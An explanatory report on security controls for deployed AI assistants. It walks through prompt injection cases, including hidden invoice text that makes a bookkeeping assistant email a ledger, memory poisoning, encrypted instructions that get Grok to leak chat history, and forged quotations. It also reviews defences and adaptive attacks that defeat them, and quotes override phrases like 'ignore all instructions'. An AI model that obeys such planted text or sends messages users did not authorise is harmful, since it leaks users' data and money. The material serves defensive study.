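# Technical controls for deployed AI assistants: prompt injection, secrets, tool permissions, tenant isolation, sandboxing and usage limits

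## How a deployed assistant works and what can go wrong

An AI assistant combines a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, with ordinary programs that give the model documents to read and carry out the requests it writes. Businesses use such assistants to answer customers, sort mail, write code and move money, and anyone whose text reaches an assistant has some chance of steering it. The technical controls against this are software measures. Some keep things separate, such as a stranger's text and the owner's instructions, or one customer's files and another's. Others limit what the assistant can reach, send, run or spend.

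### From text to action

The deployer is the organisation that builds a product on a language model and offers it to users. Each time the assistant has to respond, the deployer's software assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives for that response. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions about the assistant's job and its limits. The user's messages come next, followed by whatever the software has fetched. One common way of fetching text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program turns every stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, and then adds the passages nearest to the user's question to the context. The model keeps nothing from one response to the next, so the software provides memory by saving notes and adding them to later contexts.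 The context also includes descriptions of the available tools, which are functions outside the model that the assistant can call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database.

The model reads all this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese site for programmers, explains that the system prompt, a user's message and a retrieved document do not differ in type. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are tokens too, and only training makes the model act on them. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a form field and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs,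 another security company, that language models have no equivalent, so every mitigation makes an attack less likely but cannot rule it out.

A deployed assistant carries out tasks by running a language model in a loop. The program that runs the loop is called the harness. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the harness as the layer that manages prompts, tool access and the flow of steps. The model reads the context and writes either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and the values to give it. The harness checks the call against any rules the deployer has written and runs the tool. It then adds the tool's output to the context and passes the context back to the model, which writes its next call. The loop ends when the model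 writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

The model only writes text. Other software turns that text into actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, and the deployer can enforce rules at that point regardless of what the model wrote. The risk arises because the output of every tool goes back into the model's context, so an email fetched by one call can influence the next call.

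### An invoice with hidden text

Suppose a bookkeeping company sells one assistant to 500 client firms. The company is the deployer, and each client firm is a tenant, a customer that shares the system with others. For each firm, the assistant reads the inbox, searches past invoices, runs Python code to reconcile figures, sends email and schedules payments.

A clerk at one of the firms, a furniture maker, asks the assistant to enter the week's invoices and pay what is due. The assistant calls its inbox tool, and the harness returns eleven messages, one of which has a PDF from a timber supplier attached. Somebody has added a paragraph at the foot of the page, in white text on a white background, saying that the auditors need the full ledger and giving an address to email it to. The clerk cannot see the paragraph, but the program that extracts text from PDFs includes text of any colour, so the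 model receives it with the rest of the page. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, its next call exports the ledger and the one after that emails it to the address. The harness runs both calls because exporting ledgers and sending email are part of the assistant's job. The assistant then enters the remaining invoices and reports that it has finished.

The attacker needed only the address where the firm receives its suppliers' bills, and did not have to steal a password or break into a server. The supplier may be innocent too, if someone else has taken over its mailbox. The Frontier Model Forum describes almost the same case, in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them. It attributes the problem to the agent's ability to read untrusted text, access private data and communicate externally.

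The harm can also continue after the day of the attack. If the assistant saves a note that the auditors have a new address, the harness will paste that note into later contexts, where it looks like the firm's own information, even if the clerk has deleted the invoice. The Forum calls this memory poisoning.

### Injection, jailbreaking and plain error

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the instructions of its deployer or user. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content the assistant reads. A clerk who tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and list the directors' salaries is attempting a direct injection. The white paragraph in the invoice is an indirect injection. Indirect injections can also be hidden in file metadata, formatting code and product reviews, according to SC Media.

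Indirect prompt injection is harder for the bookkeeping company to deal with. The company can trace and suspend a direct attacker's account, but an indirect attacker can be anyone, and uses the access of the person who asked the assistant for help. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reproduces a description of such an attack by OWASP, the security non-profit whose list of risks appears below. In it, attackers plant text in a channel that needs few privileges but is trusted, such as a support ticket or a feedback form. The user's model then acts with its own higher credentials and does things the attacker could never have done directly, such as dumping a database.

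Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although writers often confuse the two. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The instruction in the invoice, to email a ledger to an auditor, is routine office work, so even a model that refused every harmful request could still carry it out for the wrong person. An attacker may use both techniques. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes jailbreaks as a way past the safeguards that developers write into system prompts. It adds that some experts compare prompt injection to social engineering because it works through plain language and needs no malicious code.

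An assistant can also cause harm by ordinary error, without an attacker. It might miss the decimal point in 1,250.00 and schedule a payment of 125,000. The Frontier Model Forum counts this as a separate source of harm, in which an agent tries to fulfil a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. A fraudulent payment and a mistaken one can look the same on the furniture maker's bank statement, which makes it hard to count incidents by cause.

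### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is best known for its ranking of security risks in web applications. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, the third version of a companion list for products built on language models. All ten categories from the 2025 edition remain, one under a new name, but only the first two kept their ranks. The earlier ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells application-security tools. The descriptions are shortened versions of Eric's.

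| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour against the deployer's intent |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Personal data, trade secrets or credentials leak out |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | The assistant has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe |
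| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the data behind training, fine-tuning or retrieval |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Use without limits drains money, blocks service or lets outsiders copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A person or program acts on a believable wrong answer |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Users extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
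| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Retrieval returns planted passages or another customer's data |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Unbounded Consumption rose four places, the most of any entry, and Excessive Agency rose three, both because of the spread of agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 systems with memory, file permissions and multi-step tasks had become the norm. Agents also raise costs, because one request can trigger dozens of model and tool calls. Improper Output Handling fell five places, even though OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically fetch links from a model's answer. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, attributed the fall to the greater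 urgency of the entries above it. The ninth entry deserves more attention than its rank suggests for a business with 500 tenants, because attackers may infer things about other customers' documents even where authentication is in place, as SC Media warns in an article produced with OWASP.

The method changed more than the order of the list did. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used classifiers to pick out the 6,639 (about 86 per cent) with enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, gave those figures to ReversingLabs, while OWASP's announcement refers only to thousands of incidents. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders reasoned that where the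 vote and the data differed widely, a single noisy year of data should be able to move an entry by a tier but not overturn the practitioners' collective view.

A large enough lead in the vote can outweigh a low ranking in the incident data. Suppose OWASP combined the two as a weighted sum, 0.75*V* + 0.25*D*, where *V* is the vote and *D* is the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten by incidents alone. If *V* and *D* were rank positions, it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which the vote and data agreed, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. Disclosure did not come first, so under this assumption the sum must have used scores, with higher scores for graver risks. Prompt injection then stays ahead as long as its lead over disclosure in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in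 the incident data, which can easily happen if the vote is lopsided.

### Where the injection incidents went

OWASP notes that prompt injection would drop off its list if raw incident counts decided the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this the "defense effect" and attributes the low count to teams' defensive work rather than to a low risk of attack.

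A simpler reading is that practitioners overrate the danger. Mend.io (2026) partly supports this in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The company argues that security practitioners think in terms of attackers, while many of the recorded failures involved no attacker and happened because the model was wrong and something downstream relied on it. Misinformation fits that account well. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list.

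OWASP's explanation does not fit its own second entry, leaks of sensitive data, very well. Companies have worked for decades to stop such leaks, so a defence effect should have lowered that count too, yet there the vote and the data agree. OWASP could fairly reply that many leaks are accidents, as when an employee pastes personal data into a chatbot, and that defences against attackers do not prevent those. But then the effect applies to some risks and not others, and incident counts alone do not show which. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful detection can hardly be what keeps the numbers low, though limits on what a fooled model can do might be. Incident counts also cannot test the explanation, because OWASP could take a high count as evidence of danger and a low one as evidence that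 defences work. A test would have to compare successful injections at companies that defend heavily with those at similar companies that do not, and public incident reports include no such comparison group.

The sceptical reading depends on a different assumption, that successful injections reach public databases. The furniture maker's stolen ledger probably would not. A vulnerability database collects reported flaws in named products. In the ledger theft, no single line of code is broken, and the firm may never notice the theft or may have reasons to keep quiet if it does. Even a reported theft might be filed under another heading, because the ledger leaked (Sensitive Information Disclosure) and the assistant could email strangers (Excessive Agency). OWASP's own diagram of the ten risks makes this easy to do. As Eric describes it, the outer ring holds the ways in, the middle ring holds the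 risks that amplify an attack, including Excessive Agency, and the centre holds the resulting harm. A report that records only the harm omits the way in. Misinformation is easier to spot, since a false answer is often visible to anyone. The data also don't support Mend.io's claim that the most *expensive* failures have no attacker, because a count of incidents doesn't measure losses.

Poor visibility and ambiguous labels therefore explain the missing injections at least as well as strong defences do. The data are good evidence that models cause harm through simple error, but weak evidence that injection is rare. The votes are also biased, because many of the people who comment on the list work for companies that sell protection. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, notes that Wilson himself is an executive at one, Exabeam. The evidence for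 Excessive Agency is stronger, because it ranks high in both the votes and the incident data. The cause of a failure also matters least for this entry, because a cap on payments limits the loss from either a fraudulent transfer or a misread decimal point.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

OWASP's central advice is to build the system around the model so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". To follow this advice, a deployer has to know which protections still work after the model has been fooled.

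A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that the model's output cannot override. For example, the bookkeeping company could write its email tool to reject any address missing from the firm's contact list. The hidden paragraph may still lead the model to write the call, but the tool checks the address against the list and returns an error every time. A probabilistic control works most of the time. Examples include training a model to disregard commands in invoices and using a classifier, a second model that scores incoming text for signs of an attack. An attacker can reword the paragraph and try again against either defence, so researchers report their attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal in a stated number of attempts.

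According to the Frontier Model Forum, an assistant's model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while tool access and the environment in which code runs can be controlled with conventional, deterministic rules. Those rules largely determine how much damage a failure can do. The Forum notes that a prompt injection that achieves little in a tightly confined agent could lead to data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

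A deterministic control applies its rule reliably, but the rule may still be a bad one. If the attacker has taken over the timber supplier's mailbox, the email tool will let the ledger out every time, because the supplier's address is already on the contact list. A stricter list would prevent this but would also stop the clerk from writing to a new accountant. The Forum accepts that deterministic controls alone may reduce usefulness too much, and suggests adding classifiers. Human approval is only partly deterministic, because the harness can reliably wait for a click but the clerk may click without reading.

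A contact list limits where the assistant can send mail, and nobody has to predict why the model might send it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, says in a ReversingLabs article that it is uncertain whether a model will be fooled, but permissions can set exact limits on what it may do afterwards. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects in the same article that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would prefer fast feedback that detects a failure, finds its cause and lets the system adapt, but even fast feedback would reach the furniture maker only after the ledger had been sent. He is right about rulebooks that try to list every good action, but a contact list only restricts who can receive mail.

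The table matches seven controls with the OWASP risks each relates to. Two risks, Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning, have no row of their own. Managing them mainly requires checking where models, software and data came from, and limits on a single request cannot replace those checks.

| Control | What it separates or limits | OWASP 2026 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction isolation | Outside text from the instructions of deployer and user | Prompt Injection (1) |
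| Secret handling | Credentials and private rules from the context | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2), Hidden Context Exposure (8) |
| Control of outbound channels | Where data can go | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2), Improper Output Handling (10) |
| Tool permissions | Which actions the assistant can take, and for whom | Prompt Injection (1), Excessive Agency (3), Misinformation (7) |
| Tenant isolation | One customer's data and sessions from another's | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9) |
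| Code sandboxes | What running code can reach | Excessive Agency (3), Unbounded Consumption (6), Improper Output Handling (10) |
| Usage limits | Requests, steps, time and money | Unbounded Consumption (6) |

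## Teaching the model to tell instructions from data

The white paragraph in the timber supplier's invoice is harmless unless the model follows it as an instruction. Instruction isolation within the model aims to let the model use outside text as information without following instructions in it. The assistant should copy the amount and the due date from the invoice, but email the ledger only if the clerk or the bookkeeping company wants it emailed. Every method of this kind is a probabilistic control, because it relies on a trained model to interpret the text correctly.

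### Marking outside text

The oldest methods change the prompt rather than the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three ways for the deployer's software to mark a document before the model reads it. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a character such as ^, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document to base64, a standard scheme that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and the model decodes it as it works.

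Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each telling the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, the attack worked 50 to 60 per cent of the time, and a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 could handle the encoded text. They advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbol can insert it to make the document appear to end early.

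Nobody had adapted those attacks to the marking, so the low rates come from an easy test. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. This version seems to have worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases. If so, the marks garble the attack more than they teach the model where the text came from. According to the paper, the method will probably do poorly in some languages.

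### Ranking the sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ranked the system prompt above the user's messages and put tool output at the bottom. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it agrees with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar. For instructions that agree, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the ranks and trained the model to write the poem it would write if given the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

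Robustness rose by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of training. The model also became more likely to refuse innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues warned that a model which never followed lower-ranked text would lose much of its ability to follow instructions. For web pages and tool results, however, they trained the model to ignore every instruction, treating each one as a conflict. That rule would cover instructions in an invoice, which reaches the bookkeeping assistant as a tool result.

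A later OpenAI paper states the ranking as an exact rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four roles, in the order system, developer, user, tool. Each role's instructions define a set *C*ᵢ of acceptable responses. The rule starts from *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

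So a lower-ranked instruction narrows the choice unless it contradicts a higher-ranked one, in which case the assistant ignores it. The furniture maker's invoice shows a gap in this rule. The clerk wants the week's bills entered and paid, and the hidden paragraph tells the assistant to email the ledger. The assistant can do both, so the sets overlap, and under a literal reading of the rule it emails the ledger. Wallace and colleagues had already closed this gap by treating unrelated instructions as conflicts too. Under the formula, the deployer has to create the conflict, for instance by adding a line to the system prompt that forbids any action requested in a document.

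Ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model's training gives text more influence once the harness labels it as privileged. Attackers have exploited this by forging role markers inside tool output. Compliance also varies widely between models, from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent across the 32 configurations that McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested in *IH-Benchmark*. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than injected text that changed the facts in an answer, so an assistant might refuse to send a ledger to an attacker but still report the wrong total.

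### A separate slot for data

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives the prompt one slot for instructions and another for data, with reserved markers between them. Ordinary software strips those markers from incoming text so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data slot contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. For each example, SecAlign, a successor, trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign applies preference training to Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published.

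Wallace and colleagues observe that the hierarchy lets a model follow a reasonable request from a lower-priority source, whereas StruQ trains it to ignore every instruction in the data slot. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds on the hierarchy by training models to treat high-priority instructions as functions and low-priority ones as the arguments to those functions.

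All of this requires retraining, so the bookkeeping company could do it only with a model whose weights it controls. The effect on usefulness depends on the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for assistants with tools. Meta SecAlign completed 73 per cent of the tasks and plain Llama 57 per cent, so the training did not visibly reduce usefulness on this benchmark.

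Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found a different problem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They asked an email assistant only to summarise pending messages, so it should have sent nothing. Some emails claimed that company policy had pre-authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while otherwise identical ones said only that an automated reply would be fine. Llama replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails claiming authority and 49.8 per cent of the neutral ones, and Meta SecAlign to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent. Because the false claim added only about four points for Llama and three for Meta SecAlign, the training seems to have made the model more likely to send replies in general, rather than easier to deceive.

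In another test, with 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything. But when the researchers asked the models to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and Meta SecAlign flagged 54.6 per cent. Training a model to ignore injected text can also make it less likely to report that text.

### Screening what comes in

A deployer can instead put a classifier in front of the assistant. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. They score each incoming text, and the harness blocks any text that scores too high. The assistant's own model needs no retraining, but every email has to wait for the classifier to score it, and a false alarm can remove a genuine invoice from the clerk's queue.

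A classifier that reads only the email often can't tell what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two versions of Prompt Guard on 8,400 emails from their paired set. They measured how often the classifier scored a random email with a false claim of authority above a random neutral one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the two versions got 0.43 and 0.59. The test is hard on products built to catch phrases such as "ignore all instructions". A human who saw only the email could not have known what the user had authorised either, but an attacker can still exploit that gap.

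Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack from August 2026 that uses encryption to get instructions past an input classifier. A web page carries the encrypted instructions along with the means of decrypting them, and a user asks Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise the page. The classifier finds only meaningless characters because it reads text and does not run code. Grok can run code, and it decrypts the instructions in its own sandbox. They come back as the output of a program Grok ran, with nothing to show that they came from an untrusted web page. Grok then sends the user's chat history to the attacker, without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning.

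Adversa, which sells security for AI agents, told xAI about the theft in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the next day that Grok was still leaking. The technique also got Google's Gemini to write things it normally refuses to write, though Adversa's success rate with Gemini had fallen sharply since June. A better text classifier would not have helped, but the harness has a record of where the encrypted passage came from and could attach that origin to anything a program produces from it. Adversa recommends this labelling, and a check on every tool call whose contents derive from fetched or decrypted text.

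### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most developers had tested their defences against fixed lists of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapt to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

Each attack repeatedly proposes texts, scores what they achieve, and revises the promising ones. In the search version, a language model rewrites the injection based on the assistant's response, for up to 800 tries. The reinforcement-learning version updates the attacking model's weights based on how well its injections work. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

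The table gives the results on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model in every row except the last. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Model Armor is Google's commercial filter. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different request, and raises an alarm if the assistant makes the same tool calls.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
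|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Meta SecAlign (own model) | 73% | 5% | 96% |

The other four defences did no better. With StruQ, the model produced the attacker's chosen phrase in every case. Data Sentinel tests incoming text by checking whether a model can still repeat a secret key while reading it. The attackers got past this check and switched the assistant to their own task with over 80 per cent accuracy. Two defences against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed 98 and 100 per cent of the time.

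PIGuard was the most resistant filter, and it reduced the assistant's usefulness by nearly half. PromptGuard barely affected usefulness but stopped almost no attacks. Resistance to the fixed attack was consistently a poor predictor of resistance to the search. GPT-5 Mini without any defence resisted the fixed attack every time, yet the search found attacks that worked on it in 75 per cent of scenarios. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's step as a company procedure that had to come before the user's task, with no obvious command to disregard anything. A filter can hardly block such texts without also blocking real procedures.

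The result has two limitations. The paper describes only the delimiting version of spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues had themselves advised against, so datamarking and encoding remain untested here. The search also received detailed feedback, including the filters' confidence scores. Someone who emails a fraudulent invoice to the furniture maker sees none of that, but a patient attacker could become a client of the bookkeeping company and practise on his own account. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, the search typically needed 14 tries.

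### Training against a live attacker

Nasr and colleagues drew a lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks had failed in the same way and only training that kept generating new attacks had produced real robustness. OpenAI has since trained language models this way on a growing scale.

Guo and colleagues build each exercise from a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that grades the answer. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tests it on a defending model and revises it based on the grade. The defending model then trains on the result. This training raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent across 16 tests, and from 44 to 100 per cent on a fixed set of injections against agents.

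A model can easily pass such exercises by refusing everything that mentions a password, so the team added harmless requests that look forbidden and marked refusals as failures. Without these requests, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95 to 83 per cent, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77 to 61 per cent. Even with them, the trained model beat an older OpenAI model in only 66 per cent of chat comparisons, down from 71 per cent before training. Then 127 paid testers attacked both the original and trained models, with a bounty for success. They broke 36.2 per cent of tasks on the original model and 11.7 per cent on the trained one. The trained model's figure fell to 7.1 per cent when a second model checked the answers.

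The attacking model in that work did not learn, but OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes self-play, in which an attacker, also called GPT-Red, and a varied group of defenders train at the same time. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body, a banner on a web page or part of a local file. GPT-Red is rewarded when an injection works, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting it and still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. The published samples include fraudulent payment instructions, according to The Hacker News.

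An earlier system, described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), found an email that made a browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of an out-of-office reply. GPT-Red, which was stronger, found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of new scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. It also practised on a simulation of a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, then got the real machine to sell expensive stock for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

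OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, the new model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it 0.05 per cent of the time.

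That last figure does not apply to the invoice, which is an indirect injection. For indirect attacks through browsing and developer tools, OpenAI reports more than 97 per cent accuracy on several of its benchmarks, which leaves a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 has also trained against GPT-Red more than against any other attacker, so a different attacker may do better. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs and must be repeated for each new model. OpenAI says ordinary capabilities did not suffer, but it has not published figures. Even so, this deployed model still does its job, and its results are much better than any in the table above.

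### Why the separation stays incomplete

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), makes the best-known argument that training cannot fully prevent prompt injection. Parameterised queries solved SQL injection because a database engine processes commands and values differently. A language model processes all its text the same way, by predicting the next token. Marking, ranking and training shift those predictions but don't give the model a separate mechanism for handling data. Developers can therefore make it rare for a model to obey planted text, but they can't rule it out.

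The premise about prediction describes current models, which could be changed. One proposal adds a learned signal to every token to show which role it came from, so an attacker can't imitate the label by writing it in the text. The model would still have to learn how to use the signal, and models don't apply what they learn correctly in every case.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a different argument, which would survive even a perfect label on every word. They borrow from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what authority it moves. In outline:

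1. Whether an action is right depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a manager really approved a refund.
2. An assistant learns some of those facts only from claims it cannot check.
3. An attacker can write the same claims that an honest sender would write.
4. The assistant then sees the same thing in both cases, so it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both.

The attack therefore succeeds with probability *p*, and the assistant blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add to 1, so better training can lower one only by raising the other.

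The fourth step is simple logic, so the argument depends on how often the second and third hold. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that their theorem does not show that such look-alike pairs always exist, since a deployer can add ways to check. But they showed that forging a claim is easy. An attacking model rewrote emails until an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message the user had not authorised. The rewritten emails usually quoted an earlier message that the user had never written. They worked in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, against 0.67 per cent for the emails before rewriting. The best emails also worked unchanged on three other models, between 63 and 93 per cent of the time.

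A forged quotation fools an assistant only if it cannot look up what the user wrote. The harness stores the clerk's messages and could check the quotation against them. A phone call may be the only way to check the bank details on a new supplier's invoice, because there may be no earlier record to compare them with.

### When outside text should give orders

Suppose the clerk opens an email from the firm's landlord and tells the assistant, "do what this email asks". The clerk has now authorized the landlord's instructions, so a model trained to ignore every instruction in an email would fail at its job. But if the email asks for a rent receipt and, lower down, for the payroll file, the clerk surely meant only the receipt. The boundary between instructions and data therefore depends on the clerk's intent, which no mark on the text can show.

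Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested something close to this with 100 short email threads. In each, a colleague asked for an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outsider, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user had added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the others. Stating limits plainly therefore helps a great deal, but most people delegate casually and may not do it.

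A README file, which explains how to install and run a software project, is harder still because it consists largely of commands. A developer who asks an assistant to build the project wants it to run those commands, so a rule against obeying documents would make the request impossible. A malicious line that downloads and runs a program can look just like a legitimate line that installs a component. Both lines come from the same file with the same label, so telling them apart requires knowing what the program does. Here it makes more sense to limit what the commands can access than to have the model sort them by origin.

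An attack can also work without instructions. In a demonstration from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), a user asks Claude's browser extension to summarise the customer reviews on a page. One review imitates the page's "Read More" button. The agent clicks it to see the rest, and the click lands on "Buy Now". The review only gave false information about the page, which instruction isolation allows outside text to do. An invoice from a hijacked mailbox in which the attacker has changed only the account number works the same way, because the clerk wants the invoice paid.

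### Whether a low failure rate is enough

OpenAI compares prompt injection attacks on its browser agent to scams. It says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks rarer and more expensive. Firms accept a similar risk when they employ bookkeepers, who can fall for forged invoices. An argument that failures will never reach zero doesn't refute this approach, because OpenAI isn't aiming for zero.

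Suppose each of the bookkeeping company's 500 client firms receives eleven messages a week, and one message in a thousand carries an attack. That makes about 286 attacks a year. If 3 per cent succeed, there are eight or nine thefts a year. If 0.05 per cent succeed, there is one every seven years, which many businesses would accept.

The estimate assumes that attackers send their text only once. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, only 0.4 per cent of the testers' attempts on the trained model worked, but they made about 52 attempts per task and broke 11.7 per cent of the tasks. Attackers can also reuse a successful text. If five hundred firms use the same assistant, they all share its weaknesses, whereas a trick that fools one human bookkeeper may not fool the next.

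The size of each loss matters as well. A failure rate of 3 per cent is a nuisance if the worst outcome is a misfiled invoice, but even rare failures may be too many if a firm could lose its whole ledger or its bank balance. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call, and to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model. OpenAI likewise tells users of its browser agent to stay logged out of sites the task does not need, which protects those accounts even if the model is fooled.

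## What an attack success rate does and does not show

The estimate of eight or nine thefts a year at the bookkeeping company's clients depended on an attack success rate of 3 per cent. Developers and security companies publish many such rates, and two rates for the same model can differ by a factor of more than a hundred because they measure different things.

### What goes into the fraction

The basic measure is the per-attempt rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of the invoice task and tries 100 malicious invoices on each. Ten of the 2,000 attempts make the assistant email the ledger, and all ten occur in two of the versions. The per-attempt rate is 10/2,000, or 0.5 per cent. The per-scenario rate, the share of versions in which at least one attempt works, is 2/20, or 10 per cent.

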